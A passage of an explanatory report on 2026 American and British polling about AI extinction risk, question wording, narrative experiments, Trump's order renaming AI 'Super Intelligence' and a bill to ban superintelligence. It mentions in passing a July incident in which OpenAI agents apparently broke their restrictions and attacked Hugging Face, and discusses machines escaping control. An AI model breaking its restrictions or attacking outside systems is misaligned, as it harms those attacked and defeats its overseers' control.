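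Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). When asked which danger worried them more, 52% named people using AI to harm humanity and 33% named AI agents acting on their own.

In a survey conducted from 16 to 18 September, CBS News and YouGov found the same order of fears among 2,051 adults. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most worried that AI models would harm people on their own initiative, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether. Most thought the United States needed AI to compete and had to develop it faster than China, and many hoped for medical discoveries.

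In a poll of 1,206 adults by CNN and the polling firm SSRS on 16 and 17 September, 88% were concerned about the possibility that AI would surpass human intelligence, the highest figure of the season, and 12% were excited about it, according to *AI가 무섭다* in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published in October, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

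British opinion looks similar. In December 2025, YouGov polled 1,287 adults in the United Kingdom and found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, with 29% of all respondents "very" concerned. The worry was therefore already common seven months before the attack on Hugging Face, the most widely reported incident of 2026.

### How the wording changes the numbers

The share of Americans who fear the worst from AI ranges from about one in six to nearly nine in ten, depending on the question. Two polls of registered voters from earlier in 2026 help show this range. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports a survey of 1,004 voters that ended on 2 March, and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 that ended on 3 June.

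| What people said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited that AI could surpass human intelligence | CNN and SSRS, September | 88% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | Politico and Public First, September | 63% |
| Extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans | Fox News, March | 52% |
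| Very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 38% |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | Jain, June | 27% |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | Politico and Public First, September | 17% |

CNN's respondents had to choose between concern and excitement, with no option for mixed feelings. The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026) makes this clear by describing them as "more concerned than excited". Pew Research Center (2026) offers a middle option in its regular question about the growing use of AI in daily life. In June 2026, 52% of its 3,488 respondents were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally. If Pew had removed the middle option and everyone who chose it had chosen concern instead, the 52% would have become 89%. This only illustrates how much a missing middle option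 can change a result, because Pew asked about AI in daily life and CNN asked about AI surpassing human intelligence.

CNN also found that 87% were concerned about the construction of data centres, which suggests that its 88% figure measures a general mood. People probably do not consider data centres and a machine smarter than humanity equally dangerous, but the question recorded only whether they were concerned, not how strongly.

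"Concern" is also ambiguous. People may be concerned about a house fire because it would be terrible, even if they think it very unlikely. Asking how likely an event is avoids this problem but creates others. In an earlier YouGov survey, 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. In the same survey, 70% said the same about nuclear weapons, 62% about an act of God and 25% about an alien invasion. Given how many chose alien invasion, some of the 44% may have been inclined to say yes to any disaster on a list.

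Answers also depend on the period a question covers, which pollsters often leave out. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults and estimated that 9% thought extinction caused by AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The phrase "one day" in Politico's summary covers both periods and any time after them.

A worried answer also doesn't mean that a person thinks about the danger much. Jain reports that only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, although 27% thought it likely to cause human extinction. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. They may not have meant "likely" literally, or they may have felt that no politician could do anything about the risk. By September the subject had become more prominent, and 64% of the registered voters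 in CNN's survey said AI and data centres would be very important in the November elections. That question was easier to say yes to, because respondents did not have to rank AI above the cost of living or health care.

### What the polls leave out

None of these questions covers whether a superintelligence would know everything, whether it would need experiments or how quickly it could act. One worried respondent might be imagining the all-knowing machine of popular stories, another a fallible system that controls weapons, and a third a terrorist who gets help from a chatbot. All three would count towards Quinnipiac's 73%. The finding that more people fear human misuse than independent AI agents suggests that many have the third kind of danger in mind, which doesn't require superintelligence.

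A poll reported by Android Central comes closer to measuring what people expect AI to be able to do. In it, 64% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would be able to do any intellectual task a human can, and 60% thought it would become advanced enough to help cure cancer and stop climate change. Majorities also thought it would become so advanced that humans could no longer control it (63%) and that it would destroy humanity (53%).

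Those answers show that many people expect very capable AI. A machine that can do any intellectual task a human can is an AGI, but it need not be all-knowing. Nor does a system have to be omniscient for people to lose control of it, since they could lose control of many ordinary systems that they had come to depend on. The poll therefore can't distinguish people who accept the case for AI risk from those who believe in a machine that foresees everything.

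Survey respondents bring their own meaning to the word "superintelligence", so using it in a question does not establish what they have in mind. Vox reported in 2023 that 63% of 1,118 Americans in a YouGov survey wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI policy, commissioned the survey. The Vox article described superintelligent AI as a system smarter than humans, then treated AGI as another name for it. It also cautioned that any poll about a technology that does not exist yet is hard to interpret.

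Open questions could reveal more about what people imagine. In Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, British adults describing AI in their own words talked about brains, machines, monsters and fakes. The survey covered 2,911 adults in December 2025 (Diffusion, *UK Compass*). "Brains" and "monsters" fit the picture of a powerful artificial mind. "Fakes" probably refers to false images and videos, which have nothing to do with superintelligence.

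People can also hold a dramatic image of AI and a practical worry about it at the same time. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that people relate to the film *The Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody". But he said his own greatest concern about AI was that self-driving trucks would take his job. A pollster who recorded only that he was worried would not distinguish between the two.

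### Whether the public overestimates AI

Experts sometimes assume that the public overestimates AI. This could mean overestimating what today's systems can do, how quickly they will improve, or what a superintelligence could eventually achieve, and the evidence differs for each.

The public is rather sceptical of today's AI systems. In a March 2026 survey by Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 76% of Americans thought they could trust information from AI hardly ever or only some of the time, and 3% thought they could trust it almost all of the time. These shares had barely changed since April 2025, although the share who had never used AI tools had fallen from 33% to 27%. People who believed that chatbots already knew everything would presumably trust them more.

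*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) tested 960 Americans' awareness of AI's mistakes, using 24 scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. The scenarios covered 12 ways in which such systems go wrong. In one scenario, a person writing trivia questions asks for African countries whose names start with K, and Waso fails to mention Kenya properly. Participants widely recognised problems visible in the chatbot's answers, such as made-up information, but were often unaware of problems that arise earlier, such as developers collecting data improperly.

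This seems to conflict with the survey that Mishra analysed, in which only about half of respondents knew what "hallucination" meant. But someone can notice that a chatbot has invented a fact without knowing the word for it. Li and colleagues also recruited their participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and its users may be more familiar with AI than most people. People who believe that chatbots look up their answers in a database can also share this scepticism, since they know that databases contain errors.

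People also don't want to hand decisions over to AI as they might to an all-knowing adviser. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of American adults have used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure without human supervision. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, would give AI no part in it. Some of these people may think AI is accurate but object to its lack of accountability, so their answers are weaker evidence of how capable they think AI is than the answers to Quinnipiac's question on trust.

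One comparison suggests that the public expects slower AI progress than experts do. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how well people predict events, asked both groups when an AI model would reliably complete tasks that take a person eight hours. The public's answer was 2037, seven years later than the experts' answer of 2030. Nobody can check either date yet, so the gap doesn't show which group is wrong. But anyone who claims that the public exaggerates the pace of AI has to explain it.

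Surveys by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies attitudes to non-human minds, seem to show the opposite. In its 2023 survey of American adults, the median estimate was that superintelligence would arrive in five years, which would be 2028. Few experts at the time expected it so soon. Together, the two results would mean that the public expects superintelligence nine years before it expects a machine that can reliably do a day's work.

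Hardly anyone could believe both if they understood the words as researchers do. The most likely explanation is that the question about an eight-hour task is more concrete. People can picture a working day and recall the last time a chatbot got something wrong, but they have no similar experience to help them judge superintelligence. A person who thinks of it as a computer that knows more facts than anyone, or that beats people at chess, may reasonably say that it is almost here. Someone who has no idea may pick a small round number such as five. The surveys also took place three years apart and used different samples, and the sudden success of ChatGPT may have made rapid progress seem more likely in early 2023 than it did later.

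The eight-hour question is better evidence about the expected pace of progress because respondents are more likely to understand it in the same way. But the answer is a date for one milestone in one kind of progress, so someone could still expect slow improvement until 2037 and then an overnight leap to superintelligence, as in the popular image.

People also often lack an opinion. Elon University's *Poll* (2025) compared 1,005 American adults with several hundred experts who had answered the same questions about AI's effect on human abilities by 2035. The public was more negative than the experts about the effect on curiosity, creativity, decision-making and the ability to think about one's own thinking. Members of the public were also more likely to say they didn't know. When a survey doesn't offer that answer, some people will guess, and their guesses will look like expectations.

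The polls don't show what people think a superintelligence could eventually do. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that 67% of American adults thought AI would one day become more intelligent than people. Many researchers share that belief, and people can hold it without thinking AI would be omniscient.

### Knowledge and worry

Several polls found more concern about AI among people who knew more about it or used it more often, which suggests that the fear doesn't come mainly from believing in an impossible machine. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024 in which 36% of all respondents, and 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In the YouGov survey that also asked about aliens, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least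 somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Li and colleagues cite a study in which participants who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks.

These findings count against the idea that ignorance explains most of the worry, but they are far from conclusive. People who say they know a great deal about AI may be wrong about that, and frequent users tend to be younger and may read more news about AI. Tully and colleagues found in experiments and surveys that people who scored higher on tests of AI knowledge generally feared AI less. The results may differ partly because tested knowledge is not the same as claimed knowledge. Fear of AI as a product also differs from concern about human extinction, and a person can enjoy using a chatbot every day while worrying about where the technology will lead.

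Job prospects predict how people feel about AI better than age or party does, according to CBS News. Those who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. Fear of losing income may make people more pessimistic about AI in general, including the risk of extinction. Alternatively, people who expect AI to become very capable may expect both job losses and greater dangers, which would be a consistent position.

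### Experiments with stories about AI

Polls can't show what causes concern, because people who hold different beliefs about AI also differ in many other ways. Experiments that assign stories to people at random avoid this problem.

*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about present harms such as biased decisions. Participants worried much more about these present harms than about extinction.

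Many critics of the extinction debate had predicted such a distraction, so this is an important result. It also supports the judgement of Swoboda and colleagues, who found little evidence for the distraction complaint. It does not exclude a very small effect. Suppose that each experiment had 3,600 participants in three equal groups, and that half the people in each group were worried about present harms. The margin of error for the difference between two groups of 1,200 would be

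1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/1,200 + 0.5 × 0.5/1,200) ≈ 0.04,

or four percentage points. A drop from 50% to 48% could therefore go unnoticed in any one of the experiments, though combining all three would narrow the margin. The experiments also tested individuals' concern. Journalists and politicians have limited time, and a story about extinction might still displace one about biased software from a front page.

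The headline experiments show that a short message about catastrophe can raise concern, but they don't show which part of the message raises it. Readers may react to the authority of whoever gives the warning, to the mention of human extinction, or to what they imagine the machine could do. A headline stating that scientists fear AI could end humanity does not specify whether the AI would be omniscient.

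In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, Young and Carpenter (2018) studied whether science fiction influences attitudes to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. People who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. Reminding people of these films before asking their opinion strengthened this link among those who had seen many of them.

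The researchers controlled only the reminder, so the link between viewing and opposition is just a correlation. The reminder's effect is experimental evidence that films can influence an answer when viewers have them in mind. This difference may explain the "Yes and No" in the paper's subtitle. Opposition to autonomous weapons is also a poor measure of fear of superintelligence. Someone can oppose these weapons out of worry that a machine with too little intelligence might mistake a farmer for a soldier.

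Field's survey of machine learning specialists showed that reading about the danger does not always change people's minds. The sample was small, and specialists may have firmer views than the public, but the contrast with Hoes and Gilardi's result suggests that the effect depends on the audience as well as the message.

None of these studies isolates the effect of believing in omniscience. To do that, researchers would have to describe a machine with the same goals to every participant and vary only what it could know and how fast it could act. One group might read that the machine understands everything within seconds, and another that it outperforms every human expert but must run experiments and can be wrong. The researchers would also have to check that participants understood the version they read, then measure how likely and how serious they thought the danger was.

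The result of such an experiment is hard to predict. An all-knowing machine might frighten people more, because nobody could defend against it, or less, because it sounds like something from a film. It might also raise the perceived danger but reduce support for safety measures, if people concluded that resistance was pointless. The fallible machine could alarm some people more than the all-knowing one, because they recognise it from their own experience of computers.

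### Real incidents and warnings from insiders

The image of an all-powerful machine has been common for decades, so on its own it poorly explains a change in opinion over a few years, though it can influence how people interpret new events. Actual incidents and warnings from people inside the industry are an obvious alternative explanation.

British polling offers some support for this explanation. In 2016, 5% of Britons named robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction (YouGov, 2023). The figure rose by ten points in 2023, after six years of tracking. ChatGPT had just become famous, and senior researchers had signed a Center for AI Safety statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Another run of warnings in September 2026 led to a new YouGov poll, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Both times, concern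 rose around the time experts were in the news, though in 2023 people were also trying capable chatbots for the first time.

Warnings from insiders can persuade only people who take them seriously. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of the respondents in the Politico survey thought that AI executives believed their own warnings about the end of humanity, while 26% dismissed the warnings as marketing. People may distrust an executive's promises and still believe a warning that seems to go against the executive's interests.

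Polls of Americans do not show a clear rise in concern about AI after the summer of 2026. In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, the share who told Pew they were more concerned than excited was two points higher than a year earlier, a difference that could be due to chance given the survey's 1.8-point margin of error. The larger increase came earlier, as the share was only 37% in 2021. At the end of September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from the end of March. If the summer's incidents and warnings had a large effect, it did not show up in answers to that question.

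A cyberattack by AI agents may persuade people that AI could threaten humanity without changing their view of how it affects their daily lives, so questions about daily life could miss the effect. Questions about extinction are better suited to detecting it, but Our World in Data points out that most surveys of attitudes to AI provide only a single snapshot and that long series with comparable questions are rare.

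In April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth, and 46% chose one of the two most concerned answers. The share was 43% when YouGov repeated the question that November, and 36% in the late-2024 survey, which used almost the same wording. Concern therefore seems to have fallen after the first wave of attention to ChatGPT, although the late-2024 survey may have used different methods.

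By September 2026 concern had risen again, but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Both groups have seen the same films and could read about the same attack on Hugging Face, so neither the popular image of superintelligence nor the incidents can by themselves explain why only liberals became more worried. Political loyalties probably matter as well, since President Trump opposed slowing AI down and dismissed fears of losing control of it.

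Other polls show that the partisan difference depends on the question and the date. In the Fox News survey of March 2026, 58% of Republicans and 52% of all voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would take control of humans. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Fox News asked about a machine takeover, whereas YouGov asked about all risks, including those to jobs and the environment. The political debate had also changed considerably between the two polls.

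In its surveys with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that opinion of AI improved for two years and then declined in 2026, most sharply among young adults. Their doubts extended to how businesses use AI and how it affects jobs, so fear of superintelligence is unlikely to be the main reason their opinion declined.

A survey that asks comparable samples the same questions before and after an event could help narrow down why opinion changed. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. The second round ended on 19 July, a day before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Another round with the same questions would show how opinion had changed since then. It would not separate the effects of the attack, the warnings and the political argument that followed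 unless the researchers also asked people which of these they had heard about and what they thought a superintelligent machine could do.

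## How the word and the beliefs enter law and politics

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, directing American government agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", or "SI". Six days earlier, two members of Congress had introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for anyone who tried to get round the ban. Trump wanted a flattering name for products people already use, but the bill concerns a technology that does not yet exist.

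### The order that renamed AI

Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the order in full. Trump's stated reason for the name change is that current technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when American scientists named the field seventy years ago. He also complained to the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*, he had also asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". More than 50,000 people responded, and 65% preferred "super". Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI.

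For now, Trump's order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. The law firm Wiley summarised that meaning in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. This definition includes programs that recommend films, and Trump did not claim that anyone had built superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

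The definition may change. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition that reflects the capabilities the order describes, along with any changes to existing laws. The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order does not require anyone to publish the draft, and the White House does not appear to have done so. Only Congress can change the definition in statutes. A broader or narrower definition would change which products fall under the laws that now regulate or fund "artificial intelligence".

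The order imposes no duties on private companies and contains no penalties, but Trump has talked as if it went much further. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". In late November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details. A binding rule would probably require a formal procedure and a cost-benefit analysis. Companies could also challenge it in court, because the US Constitution restricts the government's power to compel speech.

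White House spokeswoman Liz Huston defended the name by saying that the United States leads the world in the technology. She told reporters that the government should use a term that reflects the technology's "full promise and opportunities", according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops AI, corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event.

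The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* collects several objections. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos thought that AI developers had a strong incentive to give their products grand names, but that this one was "just marketing". Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, objected that the term "exaggerates the current capacities of AI". Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, told Newsweek that the technology industry already uses the word for an intellect far beyond human ability, so the new use would cause confusion and probably fail. Huston's defence does not address Coghlan's or Dubé's objection, because a name can express people's hopes for AI and still misdescribe the current technology.

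### The bill that would ban superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. It was unclear then how much support the bill would receive, because they had not yet released the full text (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). They released the finished bill on 23 September (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). It is numbered S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

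The sponsors of the bill to ban superintelligent AI changed their description of what it would ban between 3 and 23 September. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes the 3 September summary, which covered any AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A ban in those terms would have included AGI. The press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* shows that by 23 September the description no longer covered AI that only matched human performance.

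| Source | What it calls superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | Any AI, as federal law already defines it |
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be made to |
| Sponsors' press release, 23 September | AI that exceeds people across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Bostrom's book | An intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest |

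Neither of the sponsors' versions requires omniscience, and both are easier to meet than Bostrom's. The second half of the later version doesn't mention general intelligence, so a system that could only design diseases might qualify if it could destroy humanity that way. This fits the case for AI risk better than the popular image does.

The line would still be hard to draw. In the press release, the sponsors do not name a test score or an amount of computing power, and they don't specify whether they mean an average person or an expert. The word "most" is also imprecise, because it depends on how regulators divide up the domains. Suppose they list ten and find that a system exceeds people in six, which is most of them: algebra, geometry, chess, Go, programming and translation. If they instead count algebra and geometry as mathematics, and chess and Go as board games, the same system exceeds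 people in four domains out of eight, which is not most. A court would then have to deal with Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to measuring intelligence with a single number.

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would have the government assess the same kind of machine that Sanders and Casar would forbid. LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938*, describes these machines as systems that can work on their own for long periods, match or exceed human thinking in most domains and potentially modify themselves to escape human control.

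The bill would punish individuals with prison and companies with what its sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk explains that a court could force a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and stop doing business permanently. According to Senator Bernie Sanders' office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the prison terms resemble those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules and a procedure for reviewing models.

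That department would monitor advanced systems for as long as they exist and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Officials could destroy a machine only if they had detected it and it had not already escaped. A machine that foresaw every countermeasure would make this part of the bill useless. Sanders and Casar therefore seem to expect a powerful machine that a government could still defeat, at least if it acted early.

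### When one word names a product and a banned machine

Someone who applied the order's definition to the bill would wrongly conclude that Sanders wanted to imprison people for recommending films. Amar Ujala's *एआई की जगह ‘सुपर इंटेलिजेंस’*, a Hindi newspaper report from a month after the order, says that the immigration agency ICE now refers to "SI-powered" surveillance technology in its tenders. Someone who applied the bill's definition to those tenders would wrongly conclude that ICE was trying to buy a prohibited machine.

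Judges are unlikely to confuse the two, because a law can define its own terms and the order covers only documents that are not statutes. But speeches and headlines rarely include definitions. When Casar introduced the bill, he warned that superintelligence could kill "countless numbers of people" and added that Trump "says he wants to encourage it". Trump had praised superintelligence at the United Nations that week, but he seems to have meant AI in general. In November, he wrote that he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" in a post about how rich it could make American states. Anyone who knew the word only from Casar could think the president supported a machine able to overthrow the government.

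The double meaning could distort people's view of the risk in either direction. Someone who reads on a government website that superintelligence already exists may overestimate what an ordinary chatbot can do. Someone who has used "SI" to fill in a form may find a proposal to ban superintelligence ridiculous. Nobody appears to have tested which reaction is more common. Pollsters who ask about a ban now have to explain which kind of superintelligence they mean.

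Under Trump's order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms, so Arnold & Porter advise companies to check the language of their proposals and filings, but to keep the old terms when they cite existing laws and contracts. Wiley's lawyers point out that federal language may also diverge from international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance rules. If the SEC were to require the new term, a company that described its spam filter as "super intelligence" might mislead investors who knew the technical meaning.

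### What the renaming has changed so far

The best numbers on the renaming come from a survey that the US Census Bureau sends to businesses every two weeks. Its questions now call AI "Super Intelligence" (SI), with a note that this was "formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that, in responses collected from 19 October to 1 November, 13.9% of businesses with employees did not know whether they used SI, up from 9.6% in the previous round.

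Over the same period, the share answering "no" fell from 65.8% to 61.9%, and the share answering "yes" barely moved, from 24.6% to 24.2%. The fall in "no" answers therefore accounts for nearly all of the net increase in uncertainty. One would expect this if the new name confused businesses that had little to do with AI, while those that used AI understood the note.

The increase does not prove that the new wording changed businesses' answers, however. An analysis by the AI Observatory, cited by IBTimes UK, warned that the bureau's data files do not show when the new wording began or whether the results before and after it are comparable. The bureau describes the survey as experimental and has not explained the increase. It could find out whether the wording was responsible by giving the old version to a random half of the businesses and the new version to the rest.

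Politicians and officials have adopted the new terms less than official paperwork has. The Washington Post found that Republican politicians had used them in only about one in twelve of their online posts about AI since the order. In several hours of panel discussions at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, participants said "AI" 141 times and "SI" or "super intelligence" 25 times, or about 15% of the total. Amar Ujala reports that researchers at the Pentagon and the national laboratories still say "AI" in interviews and meetings, then hesitantly correct themselves. Agency names have been easier to change, and the Justice Department now has a Super Intelligence Task Force.

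### The race

Beliefs about what superintelligence could do affect policy more than the name does, and similar beliefs can lead to opposite policies. Trump argues for speed with the slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the slogan as part of a wider American belief in a race with China. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

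Taken literally, the slogan rests on strong assumptions. The country that reaches superintelligence first must pull ahead faster than others can catch up, turn its lead into power before they can copy, steal or counter the technology, and keep control of its own system.

Whether a small lead becomes decisive depends on how ability grows. If ability doubles once a year, a rival six months behind always has about 70% of the leader's ability, and the lead never becomes decisive by itself. In the earlier example of explosive growth, which takes 60 months, the leader's ability has grown about a million-fold by month 59, while that of a rival six months behind has grown only about a thousand-fold. The race argument therefore depends on the forecast of an intelligence explosion, which is disputed.

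Even an enormous lead in intelligence might not decide a conflict. Some analysts worry that a superintelligence could find an enemy's nuclear submarines or build a perfect missile defence. However, Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that defenders could adopt countermeasures that a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to make any advantage short-lived.

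A mistaken belief in a decisive lead could still start a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments afraid of losing their nuclear deterrent might act hastily in a crisis, whether or not the fear was justified. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win. They add that losing control of the machines is a danger earlier arms races did not have. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States risks provoking a race everyone could lose.

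Trump's slogan is hard to reconcile with his statement in September that a smart president is all the country needs to rein in AI. Both claims can hold only if AI is powerful enough to give its owner a lasting victory but still controllable by one person. The slogan is also much less persuasive if "SI" means what it means in his order, because countries have competed over electricity and the internet for decades without any of them winning.

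### The ban

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence and supporters of a race to build it often agree that it could decide humanity's future, but they disagree about whether its owners would control it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

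A March 2026 draft bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) would halt the construction of new AI data centres, and it quotes the statement among its reasons. Sanders's September bill goes further than the statement because its ban is permanent.

The argument for a ban requires only that people could not reliably control the machine, not that it knows everything. But control and superintelligence are different standards. Sanders wants to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control", and cites the July incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke their restrictions. Nobody claims that those agents were superintelligent. A ban justified by imperfect control would apply to some systems that companies already run. The July incident is only indirect evidence for a ban justified by superhuman ability.

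A ban also requires confidence that governments could recognise a forbidden system before it was finished and persuade other countries to do the same. Sanders and Casar propose international agreements and export controls for this purpose. Someone who believes in an overnight takeoff from a single secret project has reason to doubt that inspectors would arrive in time.

### Dismissal and fatalism

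The AI researcher Andrew Ng gave the best-known dismissal of AI risk in 2015, when he compared worrying about evil machines to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". The comparison implies that the problem could arise one day but is too remote to deserve attention now. This view was easier to defend before Meta and OpenAI promised to build superintelligence, although their promises do not show that they will succeed.

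Some people dismiss the danger of superintelligence as science fiction because they imagine an omniscient machine, which could not exist, and they overlook the danger from a fallible one. A belief in omniscient machines can therefore shape the policies of people who do not hold it, if they think their opponents do.

Fatalists accept an extreme view of superintelligence's power and conclude that resistance is pointless. Some of them welcome the outcome. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the trial-and-error learning method used in many AI systems, argued in 2023 that people should prepare for "the inevitable succession from humanity to AI" and not fear it. Yudkowsky was bleaker, writing in April 2022 that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem", the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend.

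Fatalism as a policy assumes both that a superintelligence would be very capable and that nobody can prevent others from building one. Yudkowsky does not accept the second assumption consistently enough to be a political fatalist, because he has campaigned since 2023 for an international halt. A person can be sure that people would lose to a superintelligence and still think that they can prevent it from being built.

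### Doubt and alarm as political tools

People may also promote beliefs about superintelligence because those beliefs are useful to them. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, the director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked whether companies might encourage doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation, as other industries had encouraged doubt about the harm from tobacco, global warming and industrial chemicals.

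Baum thought that most of the scepticism he saw was honest intellectual debate, though some of it might already have been political. He expected the danger of political scepticism to grow if AI became so profitable that large companies had a strong reason to play down the risk. He also expected a campaign of this kind to work well, since no superintelligence yet exists to settle the question and a company could easily find sincere sceptics to quote.

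Since then, the companies with the most to lose from regulation have also issued some of the loudest warnings, which complicates the picture of a campaign of doubt. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) notes that Anthropic listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risks in its share prospectus. This is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems, because companies have legal reasons to disclose every risk they can think of. Sanders's office accuses the leading companies of failing to back up their promises to halt if their systems became unsafe.

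Some critics suspect that the warnings are a business strategy. In 2023 Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear of human extinction because they wanted laws that would burden competitors who give their software away. Talk of superintelligence can also work as advertising, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. Some respondents in the Politico survey shared this suspicion.

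The two accusations are opposites, but both can be true of different companies, or of the same company at different times. Neither can show how dangerous superintelligence would be. Tobacco companies misled the public about cancer, but scientists established the danger by studying smokers. A company's interests are a reason to check its claims with people who don't share those interests, whether it predicts disaster or denies it.

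### Two presidents and two films

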